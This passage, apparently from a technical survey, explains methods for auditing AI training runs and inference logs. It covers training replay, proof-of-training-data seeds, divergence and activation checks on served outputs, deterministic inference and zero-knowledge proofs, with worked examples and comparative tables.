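Choi and colleagues kept a tolerance but took away much of the forger's freedom. Under their protocol, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data, the developer hands over a full training transcript, and it may not choose its own starting weights or data order. Both come from a seed computed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, H is a hash function and r is a random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. Public random-number generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and a shuffled order of the documents. An auditor can recompute s from the document hashes alone.

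If the developer later changes any document, the seed changes, which also changes the starting weights and the position of every document. The developer therefore can't finish a run and then find a more respectable dataset that fits the same checkpoints. It also can't craft a document to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen point in training, because it has to fix all the documents before it knows what the weights will be when each one is used.

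The auditor still has to check that the checkpoints really came from the listed data in the listed order. For this, Choi and colleagues use a habit of neural networks that they believe nobody had documented before. A model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. They measure this for a document d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out documents) − (loss on d)

where the loss is the model's error at predicting the text. Suppose the held-out loss is 3.20 throughout, and the loss on one document falls from 3.21 before its segment of training to 3.05 just after. M rises from −0.01 to 0.15, and over the following segments it fades. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens and found that, on average, M was highest at the checkpoint right after a document's own segment. They saw the same pattern in the openly published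 Pythia models, and more clearly in the version with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

This gives the auditor a test for skipped data that takes little compute. The auditor measures how much M rose during a segment for each held-out document and finds the 10th percentile of those increases. If the developer trained on all the listed documents, very few of them should fall below that level. If it skipped them all, about 10% should, because they would be unseen text like the held-out documents. So if 4% of the listed documents fall below that level, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them. With a sample of 1% of the data, this test could distinguish segments where the developer had trained on all the listed data from segments where it had skipped as little as 5%.

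The same measurements exposed a transcript spliced from two different runs, since the model at the join had not memorized data from earlier segments. They also exposed invented checkpoints placed on a straight line between two real ones. Together, the new tests required about 1.3% of the computation of the original run, excluding any replay.

The memory test can't find undeclared additions, because an auditor can't test for a document they don't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a segment, the memory test didn't detect it, but replaying the segment did, even when the addition was only 5% extra text from GitHub. The auditor still has to pick the right segment. If the developer spreads the extra data over much of the run, a few random segments will probably include some of it, and a large addition to one segment shows up as an unusually big change in the weights. A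 modest addition to a few segments is unlikely to be caught either way. Choi and colleagues also say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are two of the main reasons to ask for the training data.

### ReplayAudit

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to commercial fine-tuning, in which a client supplies data and pays another company to fine-tune a model on it. That company might skip steps, use smaller batches or invent the training log. ReplayAudit has five stages and covers LoRA, a common way of training an adapter.

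1. **Commit.** The client and the company fix the base model, the settings and the rules for choosing checks. The client commits to the dataset with a Merkle root.
2. **Train.** At each step, the company publishes a hash of a record that covers the state before and after, the batch, the loss, the size of the weight change and a link to the previous record. Every few steps it saves a complete checkpoint, including the optimizer state and the position in the data.
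3. **Seal.** After the last step, the company publishes a Merkle root over all the records, with the hash of the final weights, and the auditor acknowledges it.
4. **Challenge.** The next value from a public source of random numbers, which nobody could have known when the record was sealed, determines the steps to check.
5. **Replay.** The company opens the last checkpoint before each chosen step, along with the batches and records that follow. The auditor repeats the steps and compares every state and reported number with the record.

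The order of the last three stages matters most. If the company learned of the challenge before sealing the record, it could carry out the challenged steps honestly and fabricate the rest.

The prototype is simpler than this design. It draws its random numbers locally instead of from a public source, and it checks hashes of the batches without proving that the batches belong to the client's dataset. Xia and colleagues tested it on a 100-step run with a 7-billion-parameter model, in which they had planted a false loss at step 19, a false value for the size of the weight change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The random draw picked ten steps, including 35 and 51. The first seven passed, and the audit stopped at step 35, where the record gave a weight change of zero and the replay gave 0.085. Separate, targeted checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults. The random audit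 took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds of training, even though it stopped early. Loading the model and replaying the steps that led up to the chosen ones took much of that time.

### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are false, and the auditor checks s different steps at random. There are C(N, s) ways to choose s steps from N, all equally likely. In C(N − k, s) of them, every chosen step is honest and the cheat escapes. The chance of detection is therefore

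P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

With 200 steps and 10 checks, a single false step escapes with probability 190/200, so the auditor catches it 5% of the time. With five false steps, the chance that all of them escape is

(190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.772

and the auditor catches at least one 22.8% of the time. The last column of the table uses the same formula to find how many checks would give a 90% chance.

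| False steps out of 200 | Chance of detection with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

These chances can deter some cheating. In the earlier example, the developer benefited from lying whenever the chance of exposure was below 20%, so a 22.8% chance would deter it and a 5% chance would not.

Replay catches false steps somewhat more often than the formula predicts, because the auditor has to start from a checkpoint and repeat every step up to the one being checked. With a checkpoint every five steps, checking step 34 means repeating steps 31 to 34, which would also expose a false step 32. For one set of five skipped updates, Xia and colleagues calculated that this raises the chance of detection from 22.8% to 55%. However, the auditor can't count on detecting a false step by replaying later parts of the run.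 After a false step changes the weights, the company can train honestly from those weights, and every later step will replay correctly.

In a long run, the chance of detection depends on the share of steps checked and the number of false ones. If the auditor checks 1% of the steps and k steps are false, the chance is close to 1 − 0.99ᵏ. It passes 90% only when there are at least 230 false steps, whether the run has 100,000 steps or a million. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a developer who cheats throughout, for example by using an undeclared book collection in every batch, but likely to miss one who cheats in a single step. In the run that Donaghy and colleagues made fully replayable, a typical step used 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens. One step of that size could easily include the few documents needed to plant a backdoor, though their effect might fade as training continued.

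### Choosing steps that look suspicious

Xia and colleagues tried to get more from each check by focusing on steps that look odd. Their system ranks steps by sudden changes in the reported loss and by unusual weight changes, then gives about 80% of the checks to the top 15% and draws the rest at random from all the others. Proof-of-Learning also favoured suspicious steps, but its rule was predictable. With Xia and colleagues' system, chance still decides which steps the auditor opens, and any step in the run can be checked as long as some checks are set aside for the lower-ranked steps.

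The ranking works for some kinds of cheating. The researchers secretly quadrupled the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) at a total of 15 steps across three 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Nine of those steps ranked in the top 15%. When they skipped 15 updates instead, only one ranked that high, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance.

They then measured how this changes the number of checks and the audit time, using a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and aiming for a 90% chance of picking a false step. With ten steps at the wrong learning rate, the auditor needed 6 checks instead of 20, and the median audit time fell by 67%. With five such steps, the auditor needed 12 checks instead of 37, and the time fell by 49%. But with five skipped updates, none of which looked suspicious, the auditor needed 46 checks instead of 37, and the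 audit took 38% longer.

A real auditor would not know which case applied. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they set the number of checks by looking at where they had put the false steps. The company also supplies the numbers used in the ranking. When the researchers replaced the suspicious values with smooth ones, the 200-step audit needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random sampling. A company that invents smooth values still risks a mismatch if the auditor replays those steps, but the smooth values make the auditor less likely to choose them. Until someone shows how to set the number of checks without knowing where the false steps are, random sampling is safer because its chance of success doesn't depend on anything the company reports.

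### Exact replay and its price

All of this assumes that an honest replay matches exactly. In ReplayAudit's tests, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched to the last bit. Deterministic training changed the models' accuracy at predicting the next token by at most 0.011 percentage points. The auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

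For the 7-billion-parameter model, the full system made each training step 13% slower with texts of 512 tokens and 50% slower with texts of 2,048 tokens. Nearly all of the delay came from the deterministic routines. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1%, so a developer that already trains deterministically could keep auditable records with almost no further slowdown.

Donaghy and colleagues accepted a much larger slowdown so that an auditor can replay their run on ordinary processors, consumer graphics cards or Apple computers. They trained on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about 28 days. One machine can't repeat all of that, so they want many volunteers to certify a few steps each until they have covered the whole run.

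A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 chips, so it would take about 22 minutes on one chip of the same kind. Reaching a randomly chosen step from the last full checkpoint means repeating about 50 steps on average, which would take one chip roughly 19 hours. It therefore makes more sense to give each volunteer a whole stretch between checkpoints than a scattered selection of steps. Repeating the entire run would take one chip more than three and a half years, and this is a small model by current standards.

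### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does the replaying on the developer's side. It is meant mainly for research papers, whose readers can't afford to repeat the training behind a claimed result. An attesting program runs next to the training code, records every update, replays about 1% of them on the spot and signs the results. Outsiders check the signed certificate, which takes far less computation than training.

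Saving or hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the program stores a projection. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of perpendicular directions and hashes the much smaller result. For example, if a model has just two weights, 3 and 4, and the single direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Changing the first weight to 3.1 raises the projection to 5.06, which reveals the change. To keep the projection at 5, someone would have to change both weights in exactly the right proportion. In a real model, a change that leaves the projection intact has to alter a great many weights, so the program is likely to detect it when it compares a randomly chosen weight during a replay.

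The program also hashes each batch as a whole, and it hashes each run of consecutive tokens of a set length so that an outsider can look up a passage. Liu and Sharma support two kinds of query, one to show that a passage was in the training data and one to show that it was not. Because the hashes match only exact text, they miss paraphrases.

What the certificate can establish depends on what the developer publishes. If the data, training method and weights are all open, it can confirm which data went into the model and that the test questions were not among them. If only the weights are open, it can still confirm that the test questions were absent, but not what the full training set was. If the model is available only through an API, it can confirm neither, because outsiders have no weights to compare with the certificate.

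Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They swapped, added and removed training text. At the rates that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, the system detected the change almost every time with only 1% of updates replayed. They also tried to train a small model to behave differently while keeping its projection the same, and the check flagged every altered model they report. For the 2.02-billion-parameter model, split across two chips, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

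The detection figures come from experiments in which the false data was spread evenly over the run, which is the case that sampling handles best. Liu and Sharma also suggest that if 1% of updates are checked, a cheat would need about 100 complete training runs to get one past the system. That estimate is right for runs with around 460 false updates each, but a run with only one false update would go undetected 99% of the time.

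### Can the trainer forge the witness?

A certificate from Training Witnesses is only as reliable as the program that signs it. The program repeats training steps on the trainer's machine and the auditor sees only the signed results, whereas in ReplayAudit the auditor repeats the steps on its own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer has full control over the training script, data, memory and storage, but can't imitate the program, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the certificate.

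The scheme hides the signing keys in deliberately scrambled code, using white-box cryptography. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign replays that never took place, and neither the projections nor the random checks would reveal it. Software companies have long protected films and games in similar ways, and determined people have often extracted the keys. An AI company would have more skill than most of those people and far more to gain.

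Liu and Sharma acknowledge this trade-off. Their security proof allows for a stronger link, in which cryptography proves which program ran, but they chose scrambled code for speed. The low overheads they measured therefore apply to the version with the weaker guarantee. That version may be good enough for a research leaderboard, where a cheater gains only a better rank, but a regulator would want to repeat the steps itself or run the attesting program on hardware that the trainer can't open.

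### What the auditor gets to see

Replay requires the developer to trust the auditor a good deal. To check one step in ReplayAudit, the auditor receives a full checkpoint and the actual training text of every batch since that checkpoint. Choi and colleagues ask for the data, the code and the weights. A developer whose weights are worth billions of dollars has good reason to hesitate, because anyone who steals the auditor's copy has the model.

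The auditor also sees a larger share of the data when training makes more passes over it. An auditor who repeats a random 10% of the steps in every pass will have seen 10% of the documents after one pass and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) after ten, according to a formula from Jia and colleagues.

Choi and colleagues suggest running the audit on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer sends only hashes to the auditor and the data and weights never leave the cluster. The certificate in Training Witnesses discloses less because it consists mostly of hashes. But anyone who has a passage can look it up in the certificate, which is useful to an author but may be a problem for a hospital whose records went into the model. A zero-knowledge proof would disclose even less but take much more computation.

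An auditor who sees the entire record can still miss harmful data that the developer honestly declared, or a second training run that the developer never mentioned.

### What remains untested at frontier scale

These experiments are much smaller than a frontier training run. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 chips, ReplayAudit fine-tuned adapters, and Liu and Sharma used two chips for their largest model. A frontier run uses thousands of chips, some of which fail along the way, and the developer may change settings or restart from an earlier point several times. Donaghy and colleagues handled similar interruptions on a smaller scale. Engineering problems split their run into seven parts, and they used the hashes of repeated steps to confirm that each restart had followed the same path.

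Checkpoints grow with the model. In the formats that Donaghy and colleagues used, each one takes about 10 bytes per parameter, two for the weight and eight for the optimizer state. That comes to 16 gigabytes for their model. For a model with a trillion parameters it would be 10 terabytes, and a hundred checkpoints would take up a petabyte. A company that trains such models can afford that much storage, but an auditor would also need a cluster big enough to run a single training step. To get around this, Choi and colleagues propose that the developer retrain a disputed stretch on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together, so that the auditor can narrow the stretch down until it is small enough to check.

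Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them and learns from the scores, may be the hardest case. Developers now do much of their later training this way. Choi and colleagues exclude it because their seed depends on a dataset that exists before training starts. The tests of ReplayAudit, Training Witnesses and Donaghy and colleagues' method did not include it. An auditor could treat the recorded answers as training data and replay the weight updates, but would still have to check whether the model really gave those answers.

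## Checking an inference log by recomputing outputs

Replaying a chatbot's answer takes far less computation than replaying a training run. The auditor loads the model, gives it the logged input and compares the result with the logged output. If the operator used a cheaper model or edited the reply afterwards, the two outputs should differ. The comparison is fair only if the log contains everything that influenced the reply.

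| Field | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Weight hash, numerical precision, adapters | Each changes the model that computes the reply |
| Full input, including system prompt, chat template and earlier messages | The user sees only part of what the model reads |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Web pages and databases change |
| Sampling settings and random seed | They decide which of several likely words the software picks |
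| Output, as tokens | Different tokens can spell the same text |
| Chip type and number, software versions, batch size at each step, cache state | They change how the computation rounds |

The settings in the last row often change the generated text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a test in which changing only the attention backend, the routine that relates each word to earlier ones, changed the text on 39 to 55% of prompts across three model families. In another test, turning on the prefix cache, which reuses earlier work when requests begin with the same text, changed 34 to 47% of replies. Average accuracy on maths problems hardly moved, so the operator would have had no reason to notice. An auditor who didn't know about the cache could suspect an honest operator of tampering.

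A missing seed can make a replay inconclusive even when everything else matches. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The reply begins with "Yes" in the patient's screenshot and "No" in the operator's log. The model gives "No" a 70% chance of being the first word and "Yes" a 30% chance. If the auditor replays the request 100 times with fresh random numbers, about 70 replies will begin with "No" and 30 with "Yes", so the auditor can't tell from the replay which record is accurate.

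### What the seed settles

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. In a common sampling method, the software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

total = logit + T × noise

T is the temperature, which controls how varied the replies are. The seed determines the noise, so anyone with the seed can recreate it.

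In the patient's case, logits of 2.00 for "No" and 1.15 for "Yes" give the 70% and 30% chances at a temperature of 1. Suppose the seed produces noise of −0.20 for "No" and 0.90 for "Yes". The totals are then 1.80 for "No" and 2.05 for "Yes". The model should have answered "Yes" because it has the higher total, so the log is wrong. A rounding difference of a few hundredths wouldn't change which total is higher.

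In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that when the provider and the auditor used the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The operator must not be free to choose the seed after the fact, because it could try several until one produced the output it wanted. Karvonen and colleagues want services to let customers set the seed, which would also prevent this.

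### Token-DiFR step by step

Their main method, Token-DiFR, tolerates rounding differences and needs no change to the serving software if the software already accepts seeds.

1. The auditor runs the prompt and the whole logged reply through a trusted copy of the model. This reference run gives the logits at every position. It is often three to five times faster than writing the reply, because the model can process all the words at once. One early mismatch doesn't derail the comparison either, since the model always sees the logged words.
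2. The auditor recreates the noise, finds the token it would have picked and calculates a divergence score for the logged token:

   δ = total for the auditor's token − total for the logged token

The score is zero if the tokens match. In the example above, a logged "No" would score 0.25. The auditor caps very high scores so that one odd token can't dominate the result.
3. The auditor averages the scores over a batch of tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold set from earlier runs known to be honest.

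Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of faulty batches caught against the share of honest batches wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They used a stricter version that counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

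Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, or a few paragraphs. This quantization stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the KV cache (the model's stored intermediate results for earlier tokens), took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect reliably. They take longer because a slightly degraded model often matches the original on more than 95% of tokens, and matching tokens provide no evidence of a fault.

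The method is therefore better at exposing a provider that cheats consistently than at settling a dispute over one word. If 98% of tokens match when recomputed, an honest 300-token reply contains about six mismatches. An operator could hide one altered word among them if the model had assigned both words almost equal probability. A larger edit would be easier to spot, especially if the text after it no longer followed naturally.

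An auditor without the seed can still measure how likely the model was to produce the logged words, but for some faults, including quantization, this takes five to ten times as many samples as a test that uses the seed. The seedless test is also easy to fool. When researchers adjusted a quantized model's temperature until its average likelihood matched the original model's, the seedless test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

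### Storing a trace of the computation

An auditor can learn more from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before choosing each token, because these change even when the chosen token stays the same. But storing all of them would take too much space. Even for a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer alone takes 8,192 bytes per token.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced the storage needed to about 8 bytes per token. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. Storing each value with its position would take 6 bytes. To avoid storing the positions, the provider treats each position and value as a point and fits a polynomial through the points. Two points determine a line, and 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients, each of which takes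 2 bytes. With one more 2-byte number for decoding, the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day would store about 8 terabytes a day.

To check the record, the auditor reruns the text, finds the 128 largest activations and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. The auditor rejects the record if more than 38 of the values differ in exponent (the part of a number that gives its rough size) or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention backends produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests but caution that small changes to a prompt or light fine-tuning are much harder to detect.

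Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection, much as Training Witnesses does with weights. The auditor applies the same projection to the activations it recomputes and measures the distance between the results. The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 output tokens, and needed 25 to 75% less data than existing methods. The table shows the storage needed to detect a compressed KV cache with an AUC of at least 0.999.

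| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same chips | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same chips | 0.28 bytes per token | 0.56 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different chips | 7.25 bytes per token | 32 bytes per token |

Neither method would settle the patient's dispute. An operator can write any reply, run the real model over it and store activations that pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider has little reason to do this to save money, since it would have to run the expensive model anyway. I find this only partly convincing, because running the model over a finished reply takes less chip time than generating the reply with it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could let a small model write the replies and use the large one only to produce the record. For critical uses, Karvonen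 and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, which also checks how the software chose each word.

### Making replies repeat exactly

If honest replays matched to the last bit, the auditor wouldn't need a threshold. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that relies on such exact matches, so that independent parties can settle a dispute by rerunning the request and checking whether the outputs are equal.

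Recomputing outputs exactly is difficult because other people's requests affect the order in which a server adds numbers, as Thinking Machines found. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only a server's load, and its answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems changed. Batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs like the routines Thinking Machines rewrote, keep the order of addition fixed whatever the load, but they can be slow. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one such kernel for multiplying matrices ran 63% slower than the standard one. Adding a single request that needed exact repeatability reduced the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

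Several 2026 prototypes avoid much of this slowdown:

- *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in a fixed arrangement and rolls back any tokens that differ.
- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to repeatable sizes, so that most of the standard fast kernels add numbers in the same order each time.
- *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's dimensions. This added 5.4 to 6.9% to response times, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled them.
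- Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the server from switching between them as the load changes. Responses took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs.

Detent was tested on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its speed depends on settings chosen for each workload, and an auditor would need those settings in the log too.

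*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* instead proposes leaving the server unchanged and recording the batch size, one whole number per step. The paper also describes a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In one test, it matched a real chip on all 71 million intermediate values compared, so an auditor might not need to own the same hardware as the operator. The paper estimates that checking 3,200 random requests gives a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one request in a thousand, and that tens to hundreds of processors could do the checking.

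Recording the batch size can also help an auditor detect a request that the operator secretly added to a batch, because the extra request may change how the results for the other requests are rounded. This does not work with batch-invariant kernels, which round the same way whatever the batch size.

### The trouble with mixtures of experts

Most frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different expert and produce a much larger difference in the result. Karvonen and colleagues add that when experts have limited capacity, the routing can also depend on other users' requests.

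One remedy is to record the model's discrete choices. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to the numbers behind each one, including the choice of expert, so that the recomputation can use the same choices. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. In its tests of two models, with 64 and 128 experts, the router made the same choices on every system tested with the same settings.

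Routing may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. In the Bit-Exact experiments, several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results in repeated runs under fixed conditions, without a record of which experts were used. A kernel for compressed weights caused the one exception by adding numbers in an unpredictable order. But the paper's program for imitating chips doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, so for now an auditor would need matching hardware to replay them exactly.

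### Signed outputs and Anthropic's prototype

A replay can show that a log is wrong, but a signed output lets the user keep evidence of the original reply. The service signs a statement containing the time and hashes of the input, output and weights. If the patient had a signed reply beginning with "Yes", the operator couldn't later produce a log that began with "No" without contradicting the signed statement.

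meawoppl (2026), in *Sign your outputs*, calls such a signature a receipt and argues that every major AI company could already provide one, though none did as of March. The post goes too far in claiming that the receipt proves which model produced the text, since a provider could run a cheap model and sign the reply with the expensive model's hash.

To close this gap for its own models, Anthropic committed in April 2026 to prototyping "provable inference" by September 30. Its *Previous goals* page describes this as a way of signing outputs that makes them "attributable to a specific set of model weights". The company was concerned that sophisticated attackers might break in and modify a model after training.

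Anthropic considers the goal complete. In an October 19 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reports that the prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless error. It has renamed the project "inference verification" because it believes there is more than one way to achieve high assurance.

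This is a useful step, but the update describes a company checking its own systems. It doesn't explain how the check works or offer customers a signature they can verify. Outside auditors would need at least one of these before they could rely on the check.

### Why a watermark is weaker evidence

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words, instead of ordinary random numbers, to choose between equally suitable words. Someone with the key can later look for the resulting pattern and estimate the probability that Claude helped to write the text, which is a different question from whether an inference log is accurate. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act.

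The watermark doesn't identify the user or the conversation. It can't show whether Claude wrote a passage or heavily edited one, and it works poorly on short texts and most code. It usually survives light editing, whereas changing a single comma invalidates a signature. It wouldn't help resolve the patient's dispute, because both versions of the reply could carry the watermark. It also complicates replay, because an auditor needs the watermark key as well as the logged settings to recreate the word choices.

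### Who can do the replay

Even an exact replay covers only the requests in the log, so the auditor needs other evidence to find calls that the operator never recorded.

The auditor also needs the weights. If the model is open, anyone with enough computing power can download them and check a provider. Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, so they can only test the model's behaviour from outside unless the provider cooperates. The developer could give the weights to an auditor or to another party that both sides trust, but this carries the same risk of theft as a training audit.

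*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes replaying selected parts of the model inside secure hardware, so a client can check the computation without seeing the weights. IMMACULATE instead has the provider prove cryptographically how far its recorded computation departed from the promised model's. The provider keeps the weights but has to construct a proof for each request the auditor selects.

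## Proving a computation without revealing it

An auditor who replays an inference log or a training run needs the weights, and often the training data. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that need. The developer runs the computation and produces a short proof that the result is correct. Anyone can check this proof on an ordinary computer, and the weights and data never leave the developer's machines.

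The people who build such proofs think the other methods require too much trust. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the auditor wants to detect, and that trusted hardware requires trust in the chip maker's keys and firmware instead. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, similarly argue that a handful of companies own the designs of security hardware, and that states can't base a treaty on one firm's supply chain. A zero-knowledge proof depends on cryptographic assumptions instead, so two governments could accept the same proof even if they distrusted each other, the developer and the chip maker.

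### What the proof states and what it hides

Suppose a bank uses a private model to decide on loans. Last year an evaluator tested the model for racial bias, and the bank published the weight hash h with the results. Now the model has refused an applicant, who asks whether the tested version made the decision. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that can answer such questions without disclosing the model. The bank would prove this statement:

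I know weights W such that H(W) = h and f(x, W) = y

Here x is the application, y the refusal, f the model's architecture and H the hash function. The applicant sees h, x and y. The bank keeps the weights W and every number the model computes between x and y hidden. This hidden information, which makes the statement true, is called the witness. The proof must have three properties.

- Completeness means that a bank that did use the tested weights can produce a proof that the auditor accepts.
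- Soundness means that a bank without such weights has almost no chance of producing one.
- Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing about the witness except that the statement is true. Cryptographers test this by asking whether somebody without the witness could have generated messages that look the same as the real ones. If so, the real ones can't have given anything away.

The words "I know" in the statement matter because a proof that suitable weights merely exist would mean little. A hash is much shorter than a weight file, so other files with the hash h must exist, although nobody can find them. Designers therefore ask for a stronger form of soundness, in which anyone who can produce an accepted proof must hold the witness.

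A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide what the outputs reveal. South and colleagues warn that a rival could train a copycat model on the outputs in a published evaluation. To prevent this, the bank could prove only the accuracy score and keep the individual answers private. The bank also doesn't need to delay each decision until the proof is ready. South and colleagues suggest that a provider answer at once and produce the proof later, perhaps only for the answers that an auditor challenges.

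### How a short check can cover a long calculation

Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, and an auditor can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest developer claims a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The auditor picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and computes:

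A(Br) = A(17, 23) = (63, 143)

Cr = (63, 145)

The results differ, so the claim is false. The vector (1, 0) would have missed the error, but this almost never happens when the auditor draws the vector's entries from a huge range of numbers. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

Most provers for large models use a relative of this check, the sumcheck protocol. It checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the auditor sends a random number and the developer has to answer consistently. The auditor never sees the matrices, because the developer has committed to them in a form that lets it prove one value computed from them without disclosing the rest. To turn the exchange into a file that anyone can check later, the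 developer replaces the auditor's random numbers with hashes of the messages so far, whose values it can't choose freely.

### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

The shortcut relies on A(Br) being equal to (AB)r. With floating-point numbers the two may differ, because rounding depends on the order of the operations. Provers therefore work in a finite field, which usually means whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. With the prime 17, for example, 9 + 12 = 4. This arithmetic involves no rounding, so A(Br) and (AB)r are always equal.

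AI chips get their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but the field elements used in proofs can be about 256 bits wide. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a 256-bit multiplication takes several smaller ones. Until very recently, provers also did not use the chips' fast matrix units.

Networks use nonlinear functions such as exponentials and square roots, which add to the prover's work because they are awkward to express with field additions and multiplications. The prover instead lists all valid pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and proves that every pair used in the computation appears there. For 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows.

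One pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens involves about 10 trillion multiply-and-add operations, according to Xia and colleagues, and the witness has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one LoRA fine-tuning step on a model of that size takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

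Because the proof uses a finite field, the developer usually has to convert the model to whole numbers first, so the auditor receives a proof about a rounded copy of the model that served the customer. When two possible words have almost equal scores, the copy may pick a different one, and an honest provider then can't prove its own reply. Song adds that such failures leak information, because whether a proof is possible depends on the hidden activations.

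### From GPT-2 to 13 billion parameters

Early systems could prove inference only for small models. ZKML, published in 2024, took about an hour to prove one inference by a version of GPT-2. Later that year, zkLLM took under 15 minutes to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a model more than a hundred times larger. VeriLoRA extended the method to fine-tuning, which also requires proving the gradients and the weight update. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole generated reply with a single proof, which takes 1 to 3.7 seconds to check.

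| System | What it proves | Parameters | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One inference | 81 million | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| DeepProve | A whole reply, GPT-2 | 124 million | 174 tokens per minute |
| DeepProve | A whole reply, Gemma 3 | 270 million | 86 tokens per minute |

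The times come from different machines and security settings, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Proving a 300-token reply takes about three and a half minutes at DeepProve's rate for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over many machines raised the throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute.

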